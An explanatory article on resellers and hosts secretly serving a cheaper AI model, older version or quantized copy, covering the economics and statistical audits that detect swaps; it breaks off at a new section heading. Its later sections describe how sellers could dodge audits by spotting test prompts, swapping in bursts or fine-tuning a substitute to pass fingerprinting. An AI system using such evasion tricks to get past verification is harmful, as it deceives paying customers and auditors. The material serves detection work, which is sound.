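# Undisclosed model substitution by AI resellers and platforms

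## What is undisclosed model substitution, and where can it happen?

Undisclosed model substitution is answering a customer's request with an AI model, version or numerical precision other than the one the customer named, without telling the customer. The usual suspicion is that the seller wants to save money by using a smaller model, an older version, or a compressed copy that fits on less hardware. Resellers, routing services, hosting companies, apps and model developers can all do it.

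The practice is possible because most people use large models over the internet and see only the reply and the bill, not the computer that produced the reply. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a user today cannot check whether a reply came from the model the developer names or from one that a routing service substituted to cut costs. Reading the reply carefully does not help much, because output from a cheaper model would still read like a competent answer, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

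### What the customer is buying

A language model is a program that relies on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Changing the weights makes it a different model, even if the rest of the program stays the same. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell only access to the model. Others publish them, so anyone with enough hardware can run these "open-weight" models and sell the output. Models process text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and sellers usually charge per million tokens.

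To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, software picks one, and the process repeats. Decoding settings control how the software picks. The best known is temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be picked. A system prompt is text that the operator of a service places before the customer's messages, usually without showing it to the customer, with instructions about tone, rules or the assistant's name. A reasoning budget limits how many tokens a model may use to work on a problem before it answers. Harder problems tend to need more tokens, which increases computing costs.

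Quantization means storing a model's weights, or computing with them, using fewer bits. A host might do this to fit the model into less memory. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, has 400 billion weights, which take up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 400 at 8 bits, and 200 at 4 bits. A server with eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors (GPUs) has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the 16-bit version does not fit, but the 8-bit version does and leaves 240 gigabytes free. Quantization introduces rounding error in every weight, which may make no visible difference or may spoil some kinds of answer.

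*What Does Verifiable Inference Get You?* (Kind, 2025) represents inference as O = M<sub>P</sub>(I), where model M produces output O from input I under settings P. A provider can edit the prompt, change the settings, run another model, or alter the output afterwards. Only running another model is substitution in the strict sense, but all four look the same to the customer, who sees only an answer that doesn't seem right.

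### One request, from the app to the host and back

Suppose a translator types a paragraph into a paid app that advertises model A. The app adds a system prompt, names model A in the request, sets a temperature and sends everything to an API, the interface through which one program calls another. The translator sees none of this. If the app's owner has the app name model B instead, the substitution happens in the app itself, and every later party delivers what the app requested.

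The owner may buy access from a reseller instead of the developer. Some resellers have a documented arrangement with the model's developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls those that don't "shadow APIs". These services use their own credentials to sell access to closed models in regions the developer does not serve, and do not document where requests go. The paper identified 17 of them, 11 of which ran on open-source gateway software, mainly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI. A gateway presents many companies' models in one common format and handles keys, resale, routing and retries. The software is legitimate, but the common format means that the customer's program will accept a reply from model B as readily as one from model A, so a reseller can swap them with very little work.

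A router is a more open kind of middleman. The best-known is OpenRouter, which lists more than 600 models and more than 80 hosts, according to Rašić (2026) in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*. The customer asks for a specific model, and OpenRouter forwards the request to a company that hosts it, choosing the cheapest host, the fastest, or one that fits the customer's instructions. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, puts its traffic at roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. A router could send a request to the wrong model itself, or it could in good faith pick a host that does.

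A request may pass through more intermediaries than the customer knows of. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, covers an investigation by the security company Dragos, which planted fake credentials in about two million prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. The fuller Chinese edition, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), reports Dragos's finding that requests through such services often pass through more than one relay before reaching the machine that runs the model, and that every relay can see the full prompt and reply. Dragos also found resale markets in which the lowest bidder takes the request, and the sellers it traced there appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. Dragos did not test which model answered the prompts, but a relay that can read and pass on a request can generally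 also change it.

The host, at the end of the chain, loads the model's weights into its GPUs. It decides which weights to load, at what precision, and how many customers share a machine, and nobody further up the chain can see these choices. If the host is the model's own developer, or a cloud that the developer has authorised, the address is an official endpoint. Using an official endpoint avoids the middlemen, but the developer can still change what it serves under a model's name, and outsiders have no copy of a closed model to compare it with.

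The reply then returns by the same route. Rašić advises OpenRouter customers to decide which hosts they trust and pin their requests to only those. With pinning, the router no longer chooses the host, but the customer must still trust the router to follow the instruction and the host to be honest.

### The name on the reply

API responses normally include a field with the model's name, but a server writes that text and any relay can overwrite it. A seller who wanted to hide a swap would copy the name from the request. The field can therefore expose little more than a careless seller or an accidental mix-up.

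Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable, as a good deal of evidence now shows. *who do llms self identify as*, a LessWrong post, reports on 190 models that were each asked eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, five times over, with no system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. Wrong names made up about 8% of all answers but under 1% for the median model, so a minority of models produced most of them.

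Genuine models also misidentify themselves. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a smaller sweep of 102 models, reports an example from 2026 in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one question in Chinese by saying its name was ChatGPT, and another by saying that DeepSeek had developed it. That sweep went through OpenRouter, so a host could have been responsible. The larger sweep partly rules this out. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, the rate of wrong names on Anthropic's own API matched the rates through OpenRouter and on Amazon's cloud, within noise. Google's cloud gave a significantly higher rate for Opus 4.8, which the post doesn't explain. If a customer buys Claude and it answers "I am DeepSeek" in Chinese, that is therefore only weak evidence of substitution.

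Getting the expected name is no more reliable as evidence of which model is running. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi". It gave a wrong name 39% of the time in the smaller sweep, and nearly all of its wrong names in the larger sweep were Claude. A reseller who served Kimi K2.5 as Claude would therefore pass the test fairly often without trying to disguise the model.

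How often a model misnames itself also depends on the question. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid identity questions inside stories, pictures and unrelated tasks, asked up to three follow-up questions if the model dodged, and had another model judge the conversation. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which the model flatly stated a wrong identity ranged from 0% to 82%. The prompts were designed to trip the models up, so these figures don't measure how often models misname themselves when asked plainly. The rate can change quickly between versions, as it did from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for its successor, K2.6.

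Some models identify their family much more consistently. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 320 trials with four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accessed through their APIs. The models gave the right family in 314 trials and their exact model name in none. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, found much the same with the newest Claude and OpenAI models, which identified with their family but could not tell which tier or version they were. Asking these models what they are would therefore not reliably reveal that an expensive model had been swapped for a cheap one of the same family, which is the kind of swap a customer would find hardest to notice by other means.

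Variengien notes that in an ordinary chat app, a model gets its exact name from the system prompt. Whoever writes that prompt can dictate how the model identifies itself, with a line as short as "You are model A". Hosts sometimes add hidden text to prompts. The larger LessWrong sweep tested for this by sending a one-token message such as "hi" and checking how many input tokens the host counted. A count above about ten meant that someone had added text before the message. Of 238 models on OpenRouter, 58 had no host that passed. The hidden text may be harmless, and may even give the model its correct name, but it makes the model's answer worthless as evidence of which model is running.

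Linking a reply to a particular set of weights requires a proof about the computation itself. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, lets a provider publish a commitment to a model (a short cryptographic value that binds the provider to specific weights without revealing them) and then prove that the model produced each reply. It requires the provider's cooperation, so it cannot detect a swap by a seller who supplies no proof.

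### What counts as substitution

The cases differ in what has changed and in who is able to change it.

| Case | What answers the request | Who can arrange it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another model | Different weights, perhaps from a different developer | Anyone in the chain |
| Older version | Earlier weights from the same family | Anyone in the chain, while the old version is still on sale or its weights are public |
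| Lower precision | The named model, quantized more heavily than the seller states | The host, or a middleman who picks a cheaper host |
| Reduced reasoning budget | The named model, with fewer tokens to work on the problem | The host, or any relay that can edit the settings |
| Partial substitution | Any of these, on only a share of requests | Whoever could arrange the full version |

A reduced reasoning budget is a borderline case. The weights are correct, so checking them alone would find nothing wrong, but a customer who paid for long reasoning receives less than they paid for. It is unclear whether lower precision counts as substitution when the seller never stated a precision. Partial substitution is hard to detect because most replies are authentic, and any single check will probably test one of those.

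These practices count as undisclosed substitution only when the customer does not know about them. A service that says it will choose a model for each question is doing disclosed routing, even if it nearly always chooses the cheap one. A router that picks among hosts of the same model and tells the customer which host it used is also doing disclosed routing. Disclosure deep in a long terms-of-service document is harder to classify, and reasonable people will disagree about whether it is enough.

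Honest endpoints also differ from one another. Two hosts with identical weights may use different default temperatures or system prompts. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking hosts' output, notes that even with everything held equal, running the same computation twice often gives different text because of harmless numerical noise in the hardware and software. A small difference early in a reply can change the rest of it.

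Software faults can also look like model substitution. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its own service had gone unnoticed for weeks. According to *DiFR*, the bug kept the software from picking the most probable tokens, so answers to English questions sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters and code had obvious syntax errors. A customer could easily have mistaken this for a swap to a worse model, even though the service was running the right one.

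Evidence about substitution therefore needs careful reading. Zhang and colleagues, who audited three of the resellers they had found, do not take a difference from the official endpoint to identify its cause. Replies that match those of another specific model support a swap, though the match is probabilistic. Neither finding establishes what the operator intended.

### Why a seller would do it, and why many might not

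Suppose a reseller buys access to a model at $10 per million tokens and sells it at $10.50, a margin of $0.50. If it answers 10% of requests with a model that costs $0.50 per million tokens, its average cost drops to 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $0.50 = $9.05, and its margin rises to $1.45.

In general, if the reseller swaps a share *s* of requests, its margin per million tokens is $0.50 + $9.50 × *s*. Swapping just over 5% doubles the margin, because a million swapped tokens earn $10 and a million authentic ones earn only $0.50. The reseller can also use the gain to lower its price. At 10% substitution it could charge $9.55 and still keep its original $0.50 margin, while an honest rival who pays $10 would lose money on every sale at that price. A low price alone doesn't prove substitution, though, since a seller may have a volume discount. A host pays for machines rather than tokens, but it can also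 gain from substitution, because a smaller or more heavily quantized model lets it serve more customers from the same machines.

In his 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'", the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive good ones out of such a market. His example was used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad, the "lemons", but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits the average car. Owners of good cars find the offer too low and keep them. The average quality falls, buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

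In an example with tokens, again using invented numbers, a customer values a million genuine tokens at $12 and a million substituted ones at $2, but cannot tell them apart. If a share *q* of the tokens on sale is genuine, the customer will pay at most 12*q* + 2(1 − *q*) dollars per million. An honest reseller needs at least $10 per million to cover its costs, so *q* must be at least 80%. If only half the tokens are genuine, the customer will pay at most $7, the honest resellers close, and only substituted tokens worth $2 per million remain. The market can therefore survive some substitution, but too much can drive out the honest resellers.

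Akerlof's argument assumes that buyers have a fair idea of the average quality. Customers who don't suspect substitution will keep paying full price, so honest sellers are harmed only by being undercut. These customers are also less likely than car buyers to discover the problem, because a bad car eventually breaks down, while nobody may ever notice a slightly worse translation.

Reputation is the main counterweight, and Akerlof named guarantees and brand names among the things that keep such markets alive. *the unverifiable model trust optimisation*, a newsletter essay, lists reputation, contractual promises and statistical observation as what customers of these services can rely on. Reputation works better the longer a seller plans to stay in business. In the example, swapping earns an extra $0.95 a month for every million tokens of monthly sales. A seller that expects three more years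 of honest trade would lose $18 on the same volume if someone exposed the swap, so swapping for a month pays only if the chance of exposure that month is below about 5%. A seller that expects to be gone in three months would lose only $1.50, so swapping pays as long as that chance is below 63%.

By this reasoning, big developers and routers have strong reasons to behave honestly, and anonymous resellers have weak ones. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified. But misconduct damages a company's reputation only if it is discovered. It took outside researchers and a months-long investigation to show that some of OpenRouter's hosts appeared to have broken their own published data policies. OpenRouter then removed three hosts but had not named them by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind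 OpenRouter*, so a customer who bought directly from one of them would not have learned from OpenRouter that it had been removed.

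## Can a customer detect a swap from the replies alone?

A customer can usually tell when a seller has replaced the model on every request and made no effort to hide it. Catching a seller that swaps only a small share of requests is much harder, especially if the substitute is closely related to the named model. A seller that recognises test traffic can answer it with the named model and pass almost any test.

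A customer can detect a swap from the text of replies because two models given the same prompt will produce any particular reply with different probabilities. One reply seldom reveals the difference, but a few hundred can. Every test compares the replies with a genuine reference, which, depending on the test, is a set of stored replies from known models, fresh replies from the official endpoint, or the model's weights.

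A test's false-alarm rate is the share of honest endpoints, or of audits of them, that it flags. Its power is the probability that it flags an endpoint that substitutes. Suppose that 10% of sellers substitute, and that a test has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 70%. Out of 1,000 sellers, it flags 70 of the 100 that substitute and 45 of the 900 honest ones, so about 39% of the sellers it flags are honest.

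### Matching replies to known models

*LLMmap* (2024), by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, introduced a way to identify the model inside an application from its answers to a few carefully chosen questions. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which reproduced the method, describes the steps. The auditor sends eight fixed questions and keeps the first 650 characters of each reply. An embedding model converts each question and each reply into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. The auditor joins each question's list to its reply's list, and a trained neural network condenses the eight joined lists into one fingerprint of 384 numbers. The known model whose stored fingerprint is nearest to this one is the best guess.

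LLMmap names the nearest model in its library, even if the model that answered isn't in it. *Beyond QA Matching* used LLMmap to trace 22 altered models back to the models they came from. LLMmap's first guess was right for 5 of the 22, and the right answer was among its first three guesses for 11. This is a different task from checking a seller's claim, but it suggests that the name LLMmap returns for an unfamiliar variant is unreliable.

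An auditor who only wants to check a claim can treat an endpoint as genuine if the named model is the closest match, and as substituted otherwise. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to 16 genuine endpoints, and LLMmap wrongly flagged five as substituted.

### Comparing two samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for swaps. The customer sends the same prompts to the seller and to a trusted source, collects several replies to each prompt from both, and tests whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. The trusted source can be the official endpoint or, for an open-weight model, a copy that the customer runs.

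The test uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which needs some measure of how similar two replies are. Gao and colleagues found that a simple one works well. It is related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings differ. The squared MMD is:

MMD² = (average similarity among the seller's replies) + (average similarity among the genuine replies) − 2 × (average similarity between a seller's reply and a genuine one)

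If both sets come from the same distribution, replies are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero.

Suppose that, for a prompt with a one-word answer, the genuine model answers "apple" 80% of the time and "pear" 20% of the time, while the seller's model gives each answer half the time. Similarity is 1 for identical replies and 0 for different ones. Two genuine replies match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two of the seller's replies match with probability 0.5, and so do a genuine reply and a seller's reply. The squared MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

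Real samples are small, so chance alone produces some discrepancy. To allow for this, the software pools all the replies, splits them at random into two new sets, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a discrepancy as large as the real one, the test flags the seller.

With an average of 10 replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations to the model. Gao and colleagues then ran it on commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. Of 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, 11 gave replies whose distribution differed from that of the weights Meta had released. Those models are now old, and the figure does not describe today's hosts. It also does not show why the replies differed. A host could have quantized the model, fine-tuned it or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks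 text as machine-written.

### Why honest settings cause false alarms

In the fruit example, suppose the seller runs the genuine model at a temperature of 0.5, while the official endpoint uses 1. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so "apple" rises from 80% to about 94%. The weights are identical, but the two distributions differ, with a squared MMD of about 0.04. Collecting more replies makes the test more likely to flag this difference, even though the seller has not substituted the model.

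Honest hosts also differ in settings other than temperature, such as the system prompt and the repetition penalty, which makes the software less likely to pick tokens that have already appeared. They often don't document these settings.

Fang and colleagues ran five genuine models under six setups that an honest reseller might use, with various role prompts, temperatures and added reference documents. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 29 of the 30 combinations, and LLMmap wrongly flagged 19. When they retested 16 genuine endpoints without varying the settings, Model Equality Testing flagged only one. Fang and colleagues were comparing rival methods with their own and had to adapt some of them, but the result for Model Equality Testing is consistent with the arithmetic above. The test correctly detects a difference between two distributions of replies, but that difference can come from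 the settings even when the model is the same.

### Asking for facts that a model barely knows

Fang and colleagues' own method, knowledge-boundary fingerprinting (KBF), relies on answers that settings hardly change. It asks about facts that one model answers consistently, sometimes wrongly, and that other models answer differently. These facts are less familiar than the boiling point of water, for which nearly every large model gives the same answer, but not so obscure that a model guesses differently each time. In a check on four models, each repeated its own answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, and the other three matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

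The auditor needs access to the official endpoint but not to the weights, so KBF works for closed models. The auditor has the official endpoint propose obscure numerical facts in 15 subjects, including chemistry, astronomy and programming. One question made for GPT-5.4 is about the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane at normal pressure, and the stored answer is 126 °C. The auditor repeats each question under changed prompts or settings and keeps it only if the answers agree within a tolerance, such as 3 °C for boiling points. The software can also discard questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way. The answers don't have to be correct, because the test only checks whether the seller's model repeats them.

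Next, the auditor measures how often the official endpoint contradicts its own stored answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this happened on three of 224 questions (1.3%). The low count could be luck, so the auditor uses the 99% upper confidence limit, about 4.4%, as the mismatch rate. The auditor then puts the questions to the seller and counts mismatches. The test flags the seller if a model with a 4.4% mismatch rate would produce at least that many mismatches less than 5% of the time. For Sonnet 4.6, the threshold is 16 mismatches, or about 7% of the questions.

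Fang and colleagues tested 16 models against one another. They excluded swaps to a model in a higher price tier, which a seller would have little reason to make, and KBF flagged all 155 remaining swaps. It flagged none of the 16 genuine endpoints, and none of the 28 they tested in September 2026 with new questions. Zero false alarms in 44 trials is still compatible with a true rate as high as 6.6%. KBF also gave no false alarms in the 30 trials with altered settings. Once the questions exist, an audit costs about $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tested.

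KBF can still flag a genuine model. It depends on exact numbers, so a system prompt that asked for approximate answers led it to flag a genuine copy of Kimi K2. The official endpoint can also change after the auditor has stored its answers. Between March and September 2026, the mismatch rate of the official GLM-5 endpoint, measured against its own earlier answers, rose from 4.2% to 16.5%, so an auditor relying on those earlier answers would have accused an honest GLM-5 reseller of a swap.

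KBF also misses quantization. Fang and colleagues tested it on nine hosts' versions of two open-weight models, some of them stored at 4 or 8 bits, and it flagged none. They count this as robustness, since a host may have good reasons to quantize, but a customer who had paid for full precision would consider it a failure to detect the swap. A more sensitive question-by-question comparison distinguished four of the nine from the reference, so the replies contain some evidence of the change.

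Substitution is also hard to detect when the seller swaps the model for only some requests. In simulations where the auditor asked every question twice, KBF detected the swap 95% of the time only once the share of swapped requests reached a threshold, which ranged from 15% to 55% depending on the pair of models.

### Scoring each reply with the model's own weights

If the named model is open-weight, the customer can look for individual replies that it would have been unlikely to produce. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a test meant for partial substitution, where an average over all the replies would hide the few swapped ones.

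The auditor runs a copy of the named model and feeds it a prompt together with the seller's reply. At each position in the reply, the copy gives a probability for the token that actually comes next. The surprisal of that token, *s*<sub>t</sub>, is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Some passages are unpredictable whoever writes them, so the raw surprisal is not much use. The software therefore subtracts the surprisal that the model would expect on average at that position, *H*<sub>t</sub>, and divides the total by its standard deviation:

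*z*(*T*) = Σ (*s*<sub>t</sub> − *H*<sub>t</sub>) / √(Σ *σ*<sub>t</sub>²)

The sums are over all tokens in the reply, and *σ*<sub>t</sub>² is the variance of the surprisal at position *t*. All three quantities depend on the temperature *T*. A typical reply from the named model scores near zero.

Suppose a reply has 25 tokens, and at each position the named model gives one token an 80% chance and another a 20% chance. A genuine reply contains five of the less likely tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(25 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 2. A reply with exactly five scores 0, and a reply with 12 scores (12 − 5) / 2 = 3.5. The named model would rarely write a reply with 12, but another model might do so often.

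The auditor doesn't know what temperature the seller uses. If it is higher than the auditor assumes, every reply from the advertised model looks too surprising. The software therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one that brings the batch's total score closest to zero. This corrects for changes that affect all replies alike. A few replies from another model shift the fitted temperature only a little, so they still stand out after the fitting. In a test with short replies from an endpoint sold as Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, swapping 10% of the replies raised the average fitted temperature from 0.498 to 0.567.

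The software then counts the replies that score above 3. In theory, about one honest reply in 740 does so, or fewer than one per batch of 200. Penalties and system prompts push the real number higher, so Mei and colleagues set the threshold by experiment. They generated replies from the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest configurations, simulated 2,000 honest audits for each, and found the count that 95% of those audits did not exceed. The threshold is the largest of these counts. For batches of 200, it was between 5 and 8, depending on the model and reply length. With a threshold of 7, the test flags an endpoint with at least eight high scores. At 10% substitution, only about 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute, so about 40% of those must score above 3 to trigger a flag.

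The test's results depend heavily on which honest configurations it includes. When Mei and colleagues left out those with repetition or presence penalties, the test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short replies.

They tried the finished test on 26 honest endpoints, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate on any endpoint was 0.069. To measure how often the test detects swaps, they mixed real replies from substitute models into replies they had generated with the genuine model. The table gives the results for 200 requests with 10% swapped. Short replies had at most 30 tokens, and long ones had up to 400 and used the host's default settings.

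| Named model | Substitute | Power, short replies | Power, long replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from a third-party host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
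| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the named model at the same size. With long replies from the developer's platform, the test never caught the older version, even with twice as many requests (400). Even at 25% substitution, power was only 0.07. The same older version was much easier to catch when it came from a third-party host, so the substitute's settings matter as well as its weights, though Mei and colleagues don't explain the gap.

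Smaller shares are even harder to detect. In the earlier example of a reseller with thin margins, swapping just over 5% of requests was enough to double the profit. At 5%, API-TAIL's power against the older Qwen ranged from 0.00 to 0.19. A customer can make up for low power by repeating the audit, unless the power is zero. Where power was 0.19, no honest endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 0.002, so ten independent audits would catch the seller about 88% of the time and wrongly flag an honest one at most 2% of the time.

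The false-alarm figures apply only to fairly ordinary endpoints. Mei and colleagues excluded ten others that used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. One had a documented system prompt, yet the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. API-TAIL is also poor at detecting quantization, because the configurations it treats as honest include 8-bit and 4-bit copies of the named model. It almost never flagged three hosts that served Qwen at 4 bits.

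The rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu, Ye and colleagues describe in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, also needs the weights. The auditor generates many replies to a prompt with a local copy of the model, scores them together with the seller's reply, and notes where the seller's reply ranks. If the seller runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. Mei and colleagues tried this test and Model Equality Testing on short replies, with thresholds set high enough to avoid flagging the honest configurations they had used to calibrate their own method. Neither test had any power against 10% substitution with 200 requests. However, Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests, and Model Equality Testing was not mainly designed to detect partial substitution.

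An API-TAIL audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU. It needs the named model's weights, so customers cannot use it on Claude, GPT or any other closed model. For those, they must use tests that compare the seller's replies with the official endpoint's.

### How many requests does it take?

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) gives a formula for the number of requests needed to catch partial substitution. In its method, IRIS, the auditor asks for random strings, such as 16 random zeros and ones. Language models are bad at producing random strings, and their failures differ from model to model. A classifier trained on strings from known models scores each reply by how unusual it would be for the named model. A reply that scores above a set threshold counts as a "tell".

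Let *e* be the share of requests that the seller swaps, and *q* the tell rate, which is the probability that a reply from the substitute is a tell. Each reply from the seller is then a tell with probability at least *e* × *q*. The probability that *m* independent replies contain no tell is at most (1 − *eq*)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is less than exp(−*eqm*). If the customer accepts a probability *d* of missing the swap, setting exp(−*eqm*) equal to *d* gives

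*m* = ln(1/*d*) / (*e* × *q*)

If 10% of requests are swapped, the tell rate is 0.42 and the customer accepts a 5% chance of missing the swap, the customer needs 72 requests, since ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.42) = 71.3. The tell rate comes from an experiment that replaced a very small 16-bit Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, with a 4-bit copy. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, and the limits of 0.27 and 0.52 would require 111 and 58 requests. For a version with 4 billion weights, every reply from the 4-bit copy was a tell, so 30 requests would be enough. IRIS can therefore catch some quantization that KBF and API-TAIL miss.

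The formula assumes that the customer flags the seller after a single tell, which is fair only if the genuine model almost never produces one. If 5% of the genuine model's replies were tells, the chance of at least one in 72 requests would be 1 − 0.95<sup>72</sup>, or about 97.5%, and the test would flag nearly every honest seller. To keep false alarms at 5% over 72 requests, the genuine model's tell rate must be below 0.07%. To establish a rate that low, the auditor would need about 4,300 replies from the official endpoint without a single tell.

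Zhang, Zhang and Qin used a more practical test in their larger trial, on real replies from 17 models. It measures the honest tell rate beforehand and flags a seller whose rate is clearly higher. With 80 requests, its average power was 0.85 at 30% substitution and 0.67 at 20%, but only 0.30 at 10%. These averages cover the 218 of 272 model pairs that the method could tell apart well enough to test. Many of the rest were closely related, such as two sizes of Qwen3 or two members of the GPT-4 series.

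Power drops so fast because honest replies now also produce some tells. Doubling the number of requests doubles the extra tells from the substitute but increases the random variation in honest tells by a factor of only about 1.4. Detecting a swapped share half as large therefore takes about four times as many requests, compared with twice as many under the simple formula.

IRIS also raises false alarms. The average rate in the 17-model trial was 1.7%, but for one pair of models it was 56%. Fang and colleagues found that IRIS wrongly flagged 4 of 16 genuine endpoints, and 6 of 30 under altered settings. An unusual temperature is one cause. In tests by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, a small change in temperature caused false alarms in 8% of audits. Setting the temperature to zero, where a model tends to repeat the same "random" string, caused them in 60%.

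IRIS can also estimate what share of requests the seller swapped. If the substitute was in the classifier's training data, the estimate is typically within four percentage points of the true share. A customer asking for a refund would find this estimate more useful than knowing only that a swap occurred.

### When the seller recognises the test

All these figures assume that the seller treats test requests like any others. LLMmap's eight questions are fixed and public, so a seller could recognize them and send them to the genuine model. The customer would then see a perfect match, no matter how many other requests the seller sent to a different model.

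Requests for random strings are also easy to spot. Zhang, Zhang and Qin trained a simple filter on the wording of such requests, and it caught all 13 plain versions and three of four disguised ones. A second filter looked for replies that consisted only of zeros and ones. It missed every reply that put the digits inside an invented line of a device log, as the auditor had asked, and those replies still identified the model. Sellers can keep improving their filters as auditors invent new disguises. Zhang, Zhang and Qin say the main unsolved threat is a seller that recognises the purpose of a request however it is worded, which it could do by having a cheap language model read each request first.

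Ordinary-looking questions are harder for a seller to filter. An auditor using KBF can generate new questions in private and rephrase them, and Fang and colleagues caught every swap they tried with four other question formats. But they offer no protection against a seller that recognises the questions perfectly. The rank-based test and API-TAIL work on everyday prompts. With API-TAIL, a customer could in principle score replies to real past requests, after calibrating the test on similar prompts. The seller would then have no test traffic to recognise, because the customer would decide to run the test only after the replies had arrived.

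A seller can evade an audit without looking at the questions, by giving new accounts the genuine model for a month or by substituting only at busy times of day. An auditor who opens a fresh account and runs 200 requests on a quiet morning would find nothing wrong. Swaps that come in bursts are also harder to catch than scattered ones, even when the seller isn't trying to evade detection. Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated a seller that swapped 30% of requests and sent it 80 test requests. IRIS detected the swapping every time when the swaps were independent, but only 77% of the time when they came in runs of about 16. Spreading the test requests over several days and sending them from an account in normal use should reduce both problems.

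Sellers can also disguise the substitute model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work on an attack called GhostPrint, which fine-tunes a weaker model to pass for a stronger one in fingerprinting audits. Fine-tuning takes more effort than changing a model's name in a gateway, so a large operation is more likely to use it than an individual reselling access from home.

Swaps that affect only a small share of replies are hard to detect, so some researchers stopped treating text as sufficient evidence. Zhang, Zhang and Qin report that Cai and colleagues (2025) saw this difficulty as a reason to rely on trusted hardware, which can sign a statement about the code it is running but helps only if the seller agrees to use it.

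## What have audits of unofficial resellers found?

Many unofficial resellers return answers that differ from the official endpoint's, sometimes enough to halve a model's exam score. Auditors have had much less success identifying which model was answering. Zhang and colleagues audited 24 endpoints, and on a close reading of their results, only one looks like a clear case of swapping in a specific cheaper model.

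### Where the cheap tokens come from

Zhang and colleagues report that customers in China, Russia and Iran cannot buy directly from OpenAI, and that Anthropic forbids sales in regions it does not support. Resellers serve these customers, as well as others who have no payment method that the developer accepts or who want a lower price. Willison (2026) summarises Matt Lenhard's investigation of the reselling business and says the business is mostly in China.

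The discounts can be enormous. skybrian, a page of links, quotes an example from Lenhard's article in which a package worth $3,333 of official Anthropic credit cost 425 RMB. At about 7 RMB to the dollar, that is roughly $60, or less than 2 cents per dollar of credit. (The article converts this to $0.13 of usage per $1 spent, which looks like a slip for 0.13 RMB per dollar of usage.)

Efficiency could not explain such a low price. Papp (2026), in *Cheap AI Token Resellers*, describes how the sellers in Lenhard's account get their tokens for almost nothing. Some open new accounts automatically, use up the free credit and start again. Others open accounts that bill after use and never pay, or pay by card and then have the bank reverse the charge. Some use stolen cards. Resellers can also exploit other companies' products. If a shop's support chatbot is badly built, for example, a reseller can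 send its own customers' requests through it, and the shop pays for the model. Papp adds that relaying tokens is not shady in itself, but obtaining them by fraud is.

This supply can remove the incentive to substitute. In the earlier example, a reseller paid $10 for a million genuine tokens and $0.50 for a million cheap ones. A reseller who gets genuine tokens through free credit might pay $0.20 per million, which is less than the substitute costs. A very low price may therefore mean that the model is genuine and the credit is stolen. The incentive to swap would return whenever the developer closed a batch of accounts and left the reseller with more customers than credit, which would lead to partial substitution at unpredictable times.

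### Seventeen services in 187 papers

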